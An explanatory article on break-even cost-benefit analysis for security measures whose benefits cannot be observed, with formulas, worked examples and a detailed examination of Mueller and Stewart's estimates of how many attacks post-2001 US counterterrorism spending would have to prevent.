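# Break-even cost-benefit analysis for security measures whose benefits cannot be observed

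## What problem does break-even analysis solve?

Break-even analysis, or threshold analysis, weighs a measure's costs against its benefits when nobody can estimate the benefits directly. The analyst calculates the break-even threshold, which is the value that some unknown quantity must reach for the benefits to equal the costs. The threshold might be one prevented attack every 20 years, or a one-in-a-million cut in the risk of a disaster. Someone must then use judgment and whatever evidence exists to assess whether the real value is likely to be that high. American regulators use the method for many kinds of rules, and researchers have applied it widely to the security spending that followed the attacks of September 11, 2001.

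The locked cockpit door shows why security needs such a method. On September 11, hijackers got into the cockpits of four airliners and flew three of them into buildings. Airlines then fitted reinforced doors that stay locked in flight. If an airline with these doors goes a year without a hijacking, its own records can't show why. The doors may have deterred people who would otherwise have tried, nobody may have been planning anything, or the police may have arrested the plotters months before they could buy tickets.

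Waiting longer helps less than one might expect. Suppose, for illustration, that without the doors the airline would face a 5 percent chance of a hijacking each year. It would then have about a 60 percent chance of going ten years without a hijacking even if the doors did nothing, and would be certain to do so if they worked perfectly. Ten years without a hijacking would therefore be only weak evidence that the doors work.

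The airline would learn more from an actual attack, but still not enough to measure the door's benefit. If a hijacker tries to break in and fails, the door has held once. It is harder to know whether he would have reached the controls through a weaker door, because the people on board might have stopped him. Mueller and Stewart (2014) point out in *Evaluating Counterterrorism Spending* that passengers, rather than any government programme, foiled the airline shoe bomber in December 2001 and the underwear bomber in December 2009. If the hijacker does get through, the airline has seen one failure but still doesn't know how many attempts the door discouraged. The door's benefit is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without it, and nobody can observe the second.

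Most safety measures are easier to study. Cars crash often enough that researchers can compare death rates for passengers with and without seat belts, and there are long records of floods and storms. Mueller and Stewart, a political scientist and an engineer who have done much of the break-even work on American security, cite a 2010 review of how the Department of Homeland Security analysed risk. The review was by a committee of the National Research Council, which advises the US government on science. The committee judged the department's methods for natural hazards to be close to the state of the art and based on extensive data, but it found no methods adequate to support the department's decisions about terrorism.

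### What an ordinary cost-benefit analysis needs

Cost-benefit analysis starts with a forecast of what a measure will do. The analyst puts money values on the good and bad consequences, then subtracts the costs from the benefits to get the net benefit. For a measure against accidents or attacks, the main benefit is a lower expected loss, which is the size of a loss multiplied by its probability. A warehouse with a 1 in 100 chance each year of a $500 million fire has an expected loss of $5 million a year. Sprinklers that halve the chance of the fire are worth $2.5 million a year. If they cost $1 million a year, the net benefit is $1.5 million a year.

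Some of the losses are deaths, and the analyst needs a money value for those as well. American agencies use the value of a statistical life (VSL), which is the amount people will pay for small cuts in their risk of death, scaled to one expected death. *The Limits of Quantification* (Sunstein 2014) gives the figures behind the $9 million value then in use. If people will pay at most $90 each to remove a 1 in 100,000 risk of dying, 100,000 of them would together pay $9 million to prevent one expected death. About $10 million is a reasonable round number for American practice today.

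The value of a statistical life (VSL) is a rate of exchange between money and small risks spread over many people, not the price of any particular person. A VSL of $10 million does not mean that anyone would agree to die for that sum, or that a rescue crew would stop digging once its costs passed it. The evidence for the VSL is weak in places. Some of it comes from the extra pay that workers get for dangerous jobs, but Sunstein concedes that a car worker may have little idea how dangerous the job is. Risks to children are also hard to value. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees agencies' cost-benefit work, noted in *Circular A-4* (2023) that researchers can estimate what parents would pay to make a child safer, but generally not what the child would pay.

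A separate dispute concerns whether the usual value assigned to a death is too low for terrorism. A study that the Department of Homeland Security commissioned in 2010 suggested doubling that value, then about $6–7 million, for deaths from terrorism. Mueller and Stewart prefer to keep the usual value and add the economic, social and psychological side-effects of an attack separately, case by case. This lets a reader see how much of the total comes from deaths and how much from the public's reaction to them. It also reduces the risk of counting fear twice, once in the value of each death and again in the wider losses.

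Mueller and Stewart use four inputs: the cost of the measure, the losses from a successful attack, the likelihood of such an attack, and how much the measure reduces the risk. An airline knows what its cockpit doors cost. It can also make a fair estimate of the direct loss from a hijacking, using the price of the aircraft, the number of people on board and the VSL. The indirect losses, such as people who stop flying and businesses that close, are harder to estimate. For attacks that have never happened, such as a nuclear explosion in an American port, any estimate of the whole loss is close to guesswork.

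The other inputs are harder to estimate. The attack rate is the expected number of attacks per year that would succeed if the door were absent, and nobody can count those directly while the door is there. Risk reduction is the share of expected loss that the door removes. To measure it properly, someone would have to leave a random half of the world's cockpits unlocked and compare the losses from hijackings in the two groups.

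OMB's 2023 guidance describes this kind of obstacle. Sometimes the right way to measure a benefit is clear, but analysts cannot get the data or run the experiment. One of OMB's examples is a measure to keep contraband out of the country. OMB distinguishes such cases from plain uncertainty, where analysts know at least something about the odds or the range of outcomes, though it says one effect can involve both problems. Economists use the term Knightian uncertainty when people can list the possible outcomes but cannot attach probabilities to them. Hijacking is probably not quite that uncertain. Analysts can learn something from its long history, but most of that history comes from years when cockpit doors and screening were different and passengers expected to survive if they sat still.

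### Turning the question round

An analyst who doesn't know the attack rate could assume one and report a net benefit to the nearest million dollars. That assumption would determine the result, and most readers would never notice it. With break-even analysis, the analyst instead calculates how many hijackings cockpit doors would have to prevent, and over how many years, to cover their cost. This doesn't require assuming an attack rate.

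A full cost-benefit estimate gives the net benefit in money, for instance that cockpit doors leave society $40 million a year better off. A break-even analysis gives the condition under which the doors are worth having, such as preventing at least one hijacking in a given number of years. Even if that condition is exactly right, analysts still have to judge whether the doors meet it. But they have less to argue about, because people who disagree about the attack rate may still agree that it is well above or well below the threshold, and then they do not need to settle the rate itself.

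Sunstein, a law professor who defends the method, ran the White House office that reviews federal regulations from 2009 to 2012. He thinks people reason this way all the time without noticing. In *Financial Regulation and Cost-Benefit Analysis* (2015), he imagines a property company that does not know how much rent it will get for its new flats. It can still go ahead, because it knows that the investment is worthwhile if the rent is more than $800 a month and that worse flats nearby rent for $900. He also gives the example of a rule that costs $500 million, where the agency can say only that it will save between 60 and 250 lives a year. If each life is valued at $9 million, the rule breaks even at about 56 lives, so its benefits exceed its costs even at the low estimate.

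Both examples have clear answers because the decision-maker knows a minimum for the unknown quantity ($900 in rent, 60 lives). A real case from the same essay also relies on partial knowledge. In 2012 the Department of Justice completed a rule to reduce rape in prisons, at a cost of about $500 million a year. The department did not forecast how many rapes the rule would prevent, but it did estimate the value of preventing one. A survey of what citizens would pay gave about $310,000 per victim, and compensation in court decisions gave about $480,000 for an adult and $670,000 for a juvenile. The department calculated from its estimates that the rule's benefits would equal its costs if it prevented 1,671 rapes a year.

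That number is persuasive only because the department could compare it with an estimated 260,000 prison rapes a year, which meant the rule had to prevent only about 0.6 percent of them. A reader can doubt the survey, or the idea of pricing rape at all, and still find it hard to believe that a serious programme would prevent less than that. The airline can calculate how many hijackings its doors must prevent, but it has no annual count of would-be hijackers to compare with the answer. An analyst can calculate a break-even threshold without knowing the attack rate, but still has to consider that rate when judging whether the measure is likely to meet the threshold.

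When only some of a measure's benefits lack a monetary estimate, the analyst can apply break-even analysis to those alone. In 2014 the Department of Transportation required rear-view cameras in new vehicles, at a projected cost of $546 million to $620 million. It valued the benefits it could price at $265 million to $396 million. Sunstein estimates that, on most reasonable assumptions, the costs exceeded these benefits by at least $200 million. The department went ahead, citing benefits it had not priced: many of the victims are very young children, the driver is sometimes the child's own parent, and the cameras make parking easier. The break-even question is whether these benefits are together worth at least $200 million. People will answer differently, but they know how large the unpriced benefits must be to justify the rule.

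### From Hells Canyon to Circular A-4

Businesses have long used break-even analysis to work out how many units they must sell to cover their costs. In a well-known early example from the 1970s, the economists John Krutilla and Anthony Fisher applied the idea to a public benefit that nobody could price. They studied plans for a hydroelectric dam in Hells Canyon, on the Snake River between Oregon and Idaho. Engineers could estimate the value of the electricity, but no one had a good estimate of what it was worth to keep the canyon wild. Krutilla and Fisher therefore asked how large the benefits of preservation would have to be in the first year for the canyon to be worth more without the dam. They expected demand for wild places to grow over time, and cheaper ways of making electricity to reduce the dam's advantage. Both trends lowered the threshold, and the value of the recreation already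 taking place in the canyon exceeded it.

The federal government later adopted the same reasoning. Since 1993, as Lisa Robinson of Harvard's Center for Health Decision Science recounts, a presidential order has required US agencies to assess the costs and benefits of their major regulations, under OMB's oversight. OMB issued its instructions for these assessments, Circular A-4, on September 17, 2003. Where benefits that an agency cannot quantify are likely to be important, the Circular calls for a threshold or break-even analysis. The agency should ask how small the value of those benefits could be, or how large any unquantified costs would need to be, before the rule's net benefit fell to zero. OMB approaches the threshold from the opposite direction to Krutilla and Fisher, but the resulting number is the same.

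OMB told senior officials in a memorandum that its staff were checking agencies' analyses against the Circular's new guidelines, and that it could send a rule back to an agency if the analysis was deficient. Break-even analysis was clearly useful to agencies that had to justify security rules, and the Transportation Security Administration, which screens air passengers, used it for its rule on airport body scanners.

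The Circular has changed twice since then, and the 2003 version, with its break-even question, is again the government's guidance. OMB issued a much-revised version on November 9, 2023, under President Biden. *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4* lists among its main features a default rate of 2 percent for discounting future benefits and costs, support for weighting gains and losses differently depending on who receives them, and a recommendation to consider effects worldwide. The Trump administration's *Executive Order 14192* (2025), dated January 31, 2025, directed the head of OMB to revoke that version and reinstate the 2003 text. OMB issued a memorandum on the rescission and reinstatement on February 12, 2025, and its list of memoranda shows nothing further on Circular A-4 through June 2026.

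The order is better known for requiring agencies to identify ten regulations for repeal whenever they propose a new one. Regulations issued as part of a homeland security function are exempt from that requirement, but the order makes no such exception when it restores the old Circular.

The return to the 2003 text of the Circular can raise the break-even threshold for a security measure. Under that text, agencies discount future costs and benefits at 3 and 7 percent a year, rather than the revision's 2 percent, so an attack prevented fifteen years from now counts for less today. A measure with most of its cost at the start, such as a reinforced door or a scanner, then has to prevent more attacks over its lifetime to break even. A measure that costs about the same every year, such as a team of guards, is hardly affected, because discounting reduces its costs and benefits by similar proportions.

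## How is the threshold calculated?

The benefit of a security measure in an average year is the attack rate λ (the Greek letter lambda) multiplied by the risk reduction r and the loss L from one successful attack:

benefit = λ × r × L

Suppose a national railway spends $100 million a year checking bags at its main stations. A successful bombing would cost $2 billion, counting deaths, damage and lost business, and the checks reduce the expected loss by 25 percent. If bombers would succeed once every two years without the checks, the expected loss is $1 billion a year and the checks are worth $250 million a year, more than they cost. If bombers would succeed only once every 20 years, the expected loss is $100 million a year and the checks are worth $25 million.

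The break-even point lies somewhere between those two rates. To find it, the analyst sets the benefit equal to the annual cost C and solves for λ. The asterisk marks a break-even value:

λ* = C / (r × L)

For the bag checks, the threshold is $100 million divided by $500 million, or 0.2 otherwise-successful attacks a year, which is one every five years.

An analyst who has a good idea of the attack rate, but not of how well the checks work, can solve for r instead:

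r* = C / (λ × L)

If bombers would succeed once every ten years, the expected loss is $200 million a year, and the checks have to remove half of it to break even. If they would succeed less often than once every 20 years, r* is above 100 percent, so even perfect checks would cost more than they saved.

LaTourrette and Willis derived the formula for r* at RAND in *Using Probabilistic Terrorism Risk Modeling For Regulatory Benefit-Cost Analysis* (2007). They defined r by comparing the expected yearly loss with and without the measure, so r covers measures that make attacks less damaging as well as those that prevent them. It also accounts for threat-shifting. If bag checks lead some bombers to attack buses instead, the losses on the buses reduce r.

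The attack rate can be higher than one a year. Some studies call it an annual probability and report figures such as 240 percent, which means 2.4 attacks a year. (A catastrophe that can happen only once needs a slightly different formula, based on the fall in its probability.)

### Attacks averted

At break-even, bombers would succeed once every five years without the bag checks, but the checks don't have to stop all of those attacks. They remove a quarter of the expected loss, which is equivalent to stopping one attack every 20 years. The number of attacks averted per year at break-even is:

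N* = r × λ* = C / L

The risk reduction cancels out because one averted attack saves $2 billion however effective the checks are, and $2 billion pays for 20 years of checks. For a measure that limits damage, N* counts equivalent attacks, so halving the damage from two bombings is worth as much as averting one.

It is easy to confuse the number of attacks that would have to succeed without the spending with the number that the spending would have to avert. In *Balancing the Risks, Benefits, and Costs of Homeland Security*, Mueller and Stewart (2011) examined the $75 billion a year that the United States had added to its domestic counterterrorism spending. They assumed that the money reduced the risk by 45 percent and that a typical attack would cost $100 million. Dividing $75 billion by 45 percent of $100 million gives 1,667, the number of attacks that would have to succeed each year without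 the spending for it to break even. But they wrote that the measures would have to deter, prevent, foil or protect against 1,667 attacks a year. The correct number for that is $75 billion divided by $100 million, or 750.

The same error is larger in *Cost-Benefit Analysis of Advanced Imaging Technology Full Body Scanners*, where Stewart and Mueller (2011) studied the machines used to find explosives under airline passengers' clothes. They put the cost at $1.2 billion a year, the average loss at $26 billion and the average risk reduction at 7.5 percent. This gives a λ* of about 0.6 attacks a year, and they concluded that the scanners must "deter or foil" more than one attack every two years. By their figures, the scanners would have to avert only about one every 22 years. λ* is 1/r times the number of attacks that must be averted, so the error is largest for measures that remove a small share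 of the risk. It overstates that number about twofold for the counterterrorism spending and thirteenfold for the scanners.

In their 2014 article, Mueller and Stewart distinguished the number of attacks that would occur without security measures from the number the measures would have to prevent. They put the cost of the 2013 Boston Marathon bombing at roughly $500 million. If each attack costs that much and spending $75 billion a year halves the risk, the spending breaks even when 300 such attacks a year would occur without any security measures, since it would then prevent 150 of them.

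The attack rate and the risk reduction must also be measured from the same starting point. In *Terrorism Risks and Cost-Benefit Analysis of Aviation Security*, Stewart and Mueller (2013) assessed a light barrier that closes off the front of the cabin while a pilot has the cockpit door open. They estimated that other security measures would foil about 93 percent of hijackings and that the barrier would raise this to 98 percent, so they set r at 5 percent. With a cost of $13.5 million a year and a loss of $50 billion, their threshold was about one attack every 200 years.

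That 5 percent, however, is a share of all hijacking plots, including the 93 percent that would fail anyway. The barrier stops about three-quarters of the plots that would otherwise succeed. If r is 75 percent, the threshold for those plots is about one every 2,800 years. Comparing the 200-year figure with the number of hijackings likely to get past today's security would therefore set the threshold far too high. In both versions, the barrier breaks even if it averts about one hijacking every 3,700 years, because that number depends only on the cost and the loss.

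### Up-front costs and co-benefits

The formulas need a cost per year, but many security measures cost most at the start. Analysts convert an up-front cost K into an equal yearly amount over the n years that the equipment will last:

annual cost = K × i / (1 − (1 + i)^−n)

Here i is the discount rate, and the result equals the yearly payment on a loan of K at interest rate i. For the cockpit barriers, Stewart and Mueller spread the $200 million cost for the whole American fleet over 20 years at 3 percent, which gives about $13.5 million a year. Dividing by 20 would give $10 million but ignore what the money could have earned elsewhere. At 7 percent the cost would be almost $19 million a year, and the threshold would rise by about 40 percent.

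The $100 million annual cost of the bag checks could come from $500 million of scanners that last ten years and $41 million a year for staff. At a discount rate of 3 percent, the scanners cost about $59 million a year. At 7 percent, they cost about $71 million a year, which raises the annual total to $112 million. The threshold then moves from one attack every five years to one every four and a half. The effect is modest because much of the cost is for staff.

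Prevented losses need the same treatment if they change over time. LaTourrette and Willis assumed that the expected yearly loss from terrorism would stay the same for ten years, apart from inflation. The equal yearly amount is then the expected loss in any one year, whatever the discount rate. If they had expected the threat to grow, that amount would have been larger and the required risk reduction smaller.

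A measure may also have co-benefits, which are gains other than the attacks it prevents. Circular A-4, as RAND summarised it in the proceedings of a 2011 workshop on border security rules, calls for adding such gains, and any harmful side effects, to the direct benefits and costs. In a break-even calculation, the analyst can simply subtract the yearly co-benefits B from the cost:

λ* = (C − B) / (r × L)

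If the bag checks also reduce thefts and knife crime in stations, and this is worth $40 million a year, preventing bombings has to be worth only the remaining $60 million a year. The threshold falls from one otherwise-successful attack every five years to about one every eight, and from one averted attack every 20 years to about one every 33. With co-benefits of $100 million a year or more, the checks would be worth having even if they prevented no bombings.

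The threshold comes out too high if the analysis omits co-benefits and too low if it omits side costs. LaTourrette and Willis made both kinds of omission when they studied a proposed rule to require travellers to show a passport or similar document at America's land borders. They could not value faster border crossings or a possible fall in smuggling, and they had no figure for the trade with Canada and Mexico that the rule might discourage. Their loss estimates covered only the kind of direct damage that businesses insure, which also raised the threshold. When omissions push the threshold in different directions, a reader can't treat it as a safe minimum or a safe maximum.

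### The two-way frontier

The threshold of one attack every five years is correct only if the bag checks remove 25 percent of the risk. An analyst who doesn't know r can list the pairs of λ and r that just break even. Before counting co-benefits, these are all the pairs whose product is C/L, or 0.05 attacks a year.

| Risk reduction (r) | Attack rate needed to break even | Attack rate needed with $40 million of co-benefits |
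|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1 a year | 1 every 1.7 years |
| 10% | 1 every 2 years | 1 every 3.3 years |
| 25% | 1 every 5 years | 1 every 8 years |
| 50% | 1 every 10 years | 1 every 17 years |
| 75% | 1 every 15 years | 1 every 25 years |
| 100% | 1 every 20 years | 1 every 33 years |

Plotted on a graph, these pairs form a curve called the break-even frontier. The checks are worth their cost if the true pair lies above the curve. LaTourrette and Willis drew one for the border rule. The government's preferred version of the rule would cost about $360 million a year. Their horizontal axis shows the expected yearly loss from terrorism, which combines λ and L into a single quantity. If that loss is $6 billion, the rule has to reduce it by only about 6 percent. If it is $500 million, the rule has to reduce it by about 70 percent. The curve is steep where the expected loss is small, so a modest error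 in the estimated threat there greatly changes how effective the rule must be.

The frontier can also show which estimate a disagreement depends on. Suppose one railway official thinks that, without checks, bombers would succeed once every eight years, and that the checks stop half of them. Her colleague thinks bombers would succeed once every three years, but that the checks stop only a tenth. Before co-benefits, the checks pass on her estimates and fail on his, even though he expects more attacks. They pass at either attack rate if they stop half the bombers, and fail at either if they stop a tenth. The officials could therefore test the checks by sending dummy bombs through the stations and counting how many the staff find. A single threshold of one attack every five years would have drawn their attention to the attack rate, which doesn't affect the answer here.

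Participants in the RAND workshop noted that break-even analysis treats uncertain quantities as variables, and the frontier varies two of them at once. When the loss is also uncertain, the analyst can draw a separate curve for each plausible value. If a bombing cost $4 billion instead of $2 billion, every attack rate in the middle column of the table would halve.

### Small attacks and rare large ones

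The $2 billion figure for L is an average, and very different sets of attacks can have the same average. Suppose that 90 percent of successful station bombings cost $100 million each, and the other 10 percent cost $19.1 billion each because they kill hundreds of people and close the railways for weeks. The average is still 0.9 × $100 million plus 0.1 × $19.1 billion, or $2 billion. The threshold for the bag checks is therefore still one otherwise-successful attack every five years. Only one in ten of these attacks would be large, so large attacks would come about once every 50 years, but they would account for more than 95 percent of the expected loss.

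The benefit of the checks therefore depends on which attacks they can stop. If they stop a quarter of the small bombings and none of the large ones, they remove only about 1 percent of the expected loss. Bombers would then have to carry out four small attacks a year for the checks to break even. If the checks stop a quarter of the large bombings and none of the small ones, one large attack every 48 years would be enough. That is almost the same as the rate of large attacks in the mixture, because the small ones contribute so little. The risk reduction r in the formula is therefore a share of the loss, and an analyst who uses the percentage of amateur bombers caught as r could be badly wrong.

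Records of past attacks can mislead in a similar way. If a large bombing happens once every 50 years on average, there is about a two-in-three chance that 20 years will pass without one. The average loss in the records for those years would be $100 million. An analyst who used that figure as L would calculate a threshold of four attacks a year, which is 20 times too high.

An analyst can estimate a rate and a loss for each kind of attack and add up the results, which avoids relying on one average. LaTourrette and Willis took their expected loss from a commercial model, built for insurers, that covers dozens of types of attack on several thousand American targets. Experts revise its probabilities twice a year. An analyst can also calculate the threshold for a single scenario, which suits a measure aimed at one kind of attack. To illustrate this, LaTourrette and Willis divided a $425 million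 yearly cost for the border rule by $42 billion, the model's average loss from a nuclear explosion. The rule would break even if it prevented one such explosion every 100 years. The loss ranged from $2 billion to $625 billion across the model's 740 nuclear scenarios, and with the highest figure, the threshold drops to about one explosion every 1,400 years.

### Asking for more than an even chance

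The calculations so far use average values for the loss and the risk reduction. If those averages are uncertain, a measure that exactly meets the threshold has a roughly even chance of costing more than it is worth. Stewart and Mueller suggested that someone about to spend billions might want better odds, and their scanner study shows how to calculate a stricter threshold.

Stewart and Mueller gave the loss a range of $2 billion to $50 billion and the risk reduction a range of 5 to 10 percent. In a Monte Carlo simulation, a computer repeatedly drew random values from these ranges and calculated the net benefit each time. For any attack rate, the share of draws with a positive net benefit is the probability that the scanners are worth their cost. Stewart and Mueller could then look for the attack rate at which that probability reached 90 percent.

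They did this with three different assumptions about which values in the ranges were most likely. An even chance of a net benefit required between 0.6 and 0.9 attacks a year that would have succeeded without the scanners. A 90 percent chance required between 1.6 and 3.3. Below about 0.3 to 0.4 such attacks a year, the chance was less than 10 percent.

The bag checks show why the stricter threshold is so much higher. Suppose r is known to be 25 percent, but the average loss from a bombing is equally likely to be anywhere from $0.5 billion to $3.5 billion. At one attack every five years, the checks pay for themselves only if the average loss is above $2 billion, and there is a 50 percent chance that it is. There is a 90 percent chance that the average loss is above $0.8 billion, so to have a 90 percent chance of paying for themselves, the checks must do so at an average loss of $0.8 billion.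 This raises the threshold to one attack every two years. The gap between the two thresholds grows as the range of possible losses widens.

The range has to describe uncertainty about the average loss, not differences between attacks. If the analyst used the mixture of small and large bombings instead, nine draws out of ten would give a loss of $100 million. The 90 percent threshold and the threshold for an even chance would then both be four attacks a year, the same as if the large bombings did not exist. Stewart and Mueller's range for the scanners seems to combine the two. Its lower end is roughly the direct cost of losing one airliner with 300 people aboard, and its upper end allows for economic damage approaching that of September 11. Real attacks could differ by that much even if everyone knew the average loss.

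Requiring a 90 percent chance that a measure is worth its cost protects the railway from wasting money, but makes it more likely to turn down a worthwhile measure. Stewart and Mueller themselves say that governments should rely mainly on average estimates when they assess risks. If bombers would succeed once every three years, and the average loss is uncertain in the way just described, the bag checks have an expected net benefit of $67 million a year. They still fail the 90 percent test, because their chance of being worth their cost is 77 percent.

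## How many attacks would American counterterrorism spending have to prevent?

Before September 11, 2001, American governments spent about $25 billion a year on domestic counterterrorism, in 2010 prices. Within about a decade they were spending $100 billion a year. In their 2014 article, Mueller and Stewart applied the break-even test to the extra $75 billion and concluded that the increase had probably been too large.

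Most of the $75 billion comes from federal agencies. They were spending $50 billion a year more on homeland security than in 2001, and state and local governments were spending about $10 billion a year more than they had then. The remaining $15 billion is Mueller and Stewart's own estimate of how much extra the intelligence agencies spent on threats inside the United States.

Mueller and Stewart's 2011 article estimates that security also cost $57 billion outside government budgets in 2009. Airport queues took up $10 billion of passengers' time, private firms spent $10 billion more on security, terrorism insurance cost $4 billion, and the wider economy lost $30 billion. About 500 more people a year died on the roads because they drove to avoid airport delays, which added $3 billion. Including these costs would raise the thresholds by about three-quarters. Mueller and Stewart left them out,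 along with the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan, which makes the spending easier to justify.

However, some of the $75 billion pays for work that has benefits besides stopping terrorists, such as patrolling the border. Mueller and Stewart (2014) reply in *Responsible Counterterrorism Policy* that fear of terrorism motivated nearly all of the increase. But an officer hired to look for terrorists may still catch smugglers, which is a co-benefit regardless of why he was hired. Their better reply is that if just half the money went to counterterrorism, the thresholds would only halve.

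### What an attack costs

Mueller and Stewart calculated a separate threshold for each of several kinds of attack, from a mass shooting to a nuclear bomb, instead of choosing one average loss.

The shootings at Fort Hood, an army base in Texas, killed 13 people in 2009 and cost about $100 million, nearly all of it from the deaths and injuries. The Boston Marathon bombing killed three people but cost about $500 million. It injured hundreds, and the police took almost four days to catch the bombers. Visitors cancelled trips, and businesses closed in a city that produces nearly $1 billion of output a day. For attacks like the London bombings of 2005, which killed 52 people, Mueller and Stewart used a cost of $5 billion, although most estimates are closer to $2 billion or $3 billion.

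The September 11 attacks cost about $200 billion. The deaths account for about $20 billion of that and the physical damage for $30 billion. Lost economic output was $70 billion to $140 billion. Mueller and Stewart used estimates of $1 trillion for a nuclear explosion at a major port and $5 trillion for one at Grand Central Station in New York.

The table shows some of their results. Each figure is the number of attacks that would have to succeed each year, if there were no counterterrorism measures at all, for the $75 billion to break even.

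| Type of attack | Loss from one attack | If the spending cuts risk by 10% | If it cuts risk by 50% | If it cuts risk by 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fort Hood shooting | $100 million | 7,500 | 1,500 | 750 |
| Boston bombing | $500 million | 1,500 | 300 | 150 |
| London bombings | $5 billion | 150 | 30 | 15 |
| September 11 | $200 billion | 4 | 0.75 | 0.38 |
| Nuclear bomb in New York | $5 trillion | 0.15 | 0.03 | 0.015 |

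The last column is also the number of attacks that the spending would have to avert each year, however effective it is.

Mueller and Stewart based their main result on the 50 percent column. They assumed that older security measures and a more watchful public reduce the risk by 45 percent and that the new spending reduces it by another 50 percent, leaving 5 percent. Of the 300 Boston-size attacks a year needed to break even, the older measures and the public would stop 135, the new spending would stop 150, and 15 would succeed. Without the new spending, 165 would succeed. For attacks the size of September 11, the break-even rate is $75 billion divided by half of $200 billion, which is 0.75 a year, or three every four years.

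The evidence for these percentages is thin. Mueller and Stewart (2011), in *Terror, Security, and Money*, supported a similar split by citing a RAND study of shopping centres, which estimated that the six cheapest security measures would cut the risk by 70 percent and twelve more expensive ones by only another 25 percent. They also noted that the official commission on the September 11 attacks had called earlier counterterrorism work "sometimes effective", and converted this into a number using research which found that people say "sometimes" when they mean a probability of 19 to 38 percent. The result is not a measurement, but the number of attacks to avert doesn't depend on it.

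### The FBI's $3 billion

The FBI spent close to $3 billion a year on counterterrorism, so its break-even thresholds are one twenty-fifth of those for the whole increase in spending. Mueller and Stewart generously assumed that the FBI alone reduced the risk by 90 percent. Its spending would then break even if, without it, 6.7 Boston-size attacks would succeed each year. The FBI would prevent six of these, or one every two months.

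For an attack the size of September 11, $3 billion divided by 90 percent of $200 billion is 1/60, or one attack every 60 years. Mueller and Stewart thought some readers would find this rate plausible enough to justify the FBI's spending. Others might think September 11 was too unusual to plan around, since it killed seven times as many people as any other terrorist attack in history.

*Awkward timing* (Lott 2015) reports that Mueller, at a talk in Washington in November 2015, said the terrorists found in the United States since 2001 would probably have done very little damage even if the FBI had not stopped them. If so, the case for the FBI's spending depends on preventing rare, large attacks. But FBI agents can work against any kind of attack and move to new threats as they appear, while air marshals and body scanners, which together cost nearly as much, deal only with attacks on aircraft.

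### Where "four a day" came from

The best-known result of this work is that the spending would have to prevent more than four attacks a day like the attempted car bombing in Times Square in 2010. This daily rate comes from the 2011 article's figure of 1,667 attacks a year.

The 2014 figure of 300 attacks a year is much lower mainly because Mueller and Stewart assumed a larger loss from an attack. In 2011 they assumed that the Times Square bomb might have killed about a dozen people and temporarily disrupted business, at a cost of $100 million. In 2014 they grouped the same bomb with the Boston bombing, at a cost of $500 million. That change alone reduces the figure from 1,667 to 333. Raising the assumed risk reduction from 45 to 50 percent lowers it to 300.

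Journalists wrote that the government must "prevent" (Reason's *Why We Should Fear Bathtubs More Than Terrorists*) or "thwart" (Privacy SOS's *1,667 Times Square type attacks a year necessary to justify ‘security’ spending*) 1,667 attacks a year. The correct number is 750 a year, or about two a day. Mueller and Stewart, the journalists' source, made the same mistake in Slate in 2011, when they wrote that the authorities would have to foil more than four major attacks every day.

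Mueller and Stewart corrected this in September 2014, writing that the new measures would have to stop two attacks a day. In a CNN commentary the same day, *Are we overspending on stopping terrorism?*, Mueller and Stewart (2014) wrote that the spending would have to stop more than one car bomb a day. The second figure matches the result if only half the increase went on counterterrorism, though they did not mention the halving in the commentary.

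### Were there that many attacks to prevent?

Mueller and Stewart counted 54 cases in the twelve years after September 11 in which Islamist terrorists planned or carried out violence in the United States. The attackers killed 19 people, 16 with guns and three with homemade bombs. Some of the other plots were small, such as one to set off a grenade in a rubbish bin at a shopping centre. Some plotters hoped to bring down the Brooklyn Bridge or large buildings, but Mueller and Stewart judged that they lacked the means.

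To break even, the new spending would have had to prevent about 1,800 Boston-size attacks in those twelve years. If all 54 cases would otherwise have become Boston-size attacks, the total damage would have been $27 billion. By 2011 governments had already spent an extra $580 billion, so each dollar would have prevented less than five cents of damage.

Rudy Giuliani, mayor of New York in 2001, later recalled that security experts had expected dozens of attacks like September 11 over the following years. Anyone who believed that in late 2001 would have thought the $75 billion a bargain. Mueller and Stewart's argument is therefore strongest against keeping the spending so high after those attacks did not happen.

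Analysts have also made the comparison in lives. At $6.5 million per life, the $75 billion would have to save about 11,500 people a year. Downsizing Government's *Counterterrorism Spending* calculated that all American counterterrorism spending would have to save 11,796 lives a year, and compared this with the 172 people whom terrorists of every kind killed in the United States from 2002 to 2017. A commenter on the economics blog Econlib (2014) objected that deaths are a poor measure of terrorism, because attacks also frighten away tourists and their money. This objection is sound, since deaths made up only a tenth of the cost of September 11, and counting lives alone would leave out most of the benefit of preventing another such attack. But the objection doesn't affect Mueller and Stewart's main calculation, which includes economic losses.

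A more serious worry is that the 54 cases may be only the ones the public knows about. Officials received a daily list of thousands of possible threats, and some have claimed that they foiled plots they cannot disclose. Mueller and Stewart reply that the police usually publicise their successes. Washington Post reporter Dana Priest asked officials for examples of secret plots, even in general terms, and got none. For the spending to break even on Boston-size attacks, there would have to be more than 30 secret plots for each known one. For attacks the size of September 11, four or five in twelve years would be enough. So few plots would be easier to keep secret, but the authorities would then have hidden their greatest successes while announcing much smaller ones.

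Prosecutors may also have charged some terrorists with lesser crimes, such as immigration offences. By one FBI estimate, only a quarter of its terrorism cases led to terrorism charges. Even if the true number of plots was four times 54, that would be only 18 a year. The authorities deported some people convicted of lesser crimes and released others after short sentences. Mueller and Stewart found none of those released among the later terrorism cases, which suggests that few were determined attackers.

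No list of cases can include people who gave up before they made a plan. Mueller and Stewart doubt that security deterred many serious attackers, because someone who finds an army base too well guarded can choose a recruiting office in a city instead. They add that there were few plots in the months after September 11, before most of the new measures were in place. The argument about easier targets is strong for guards and barriers but weaker for border controls and undercover agents, which make an attack harder whatever the target. Khalid Sheikh Mohammed, who planned September 11, said his greatest difficulty was getting the attackers into the country, though he faced the border controls that existed before the new spending. The small number of early plots is also weaker evidence than it seems, because the public was especially watchful in those months.

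Mueller and Stewart question the argument that the police catch only incompetent terrorists while the clever ones get away, because the clever ones would then have done nothing for more than a decade. They suggest that clever people with a grievance usually realise that killing civilians would damage their cause. Even if the argument were true, it would be a strange defence of the spending, because it implies that the spending fails to stop the clever terrorists.

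### How much is fear worth?

People dread terrorism more than most other dangers, so preventing it is arguably worth more. Doubling the value of each death, as the study for the Department of Homeland Security suggested, hardly changes the result for Boston, where three deaths account for about $20 million of the $500 million loss. For attacks like Fort Hood, it reduces the number that the spending must prevent from 750 a year to about 400. If the spending prevented five attacks a year, preventing each one would have to be worth $15 billion, three times the loss that Mueller and Stewart assumed for London.

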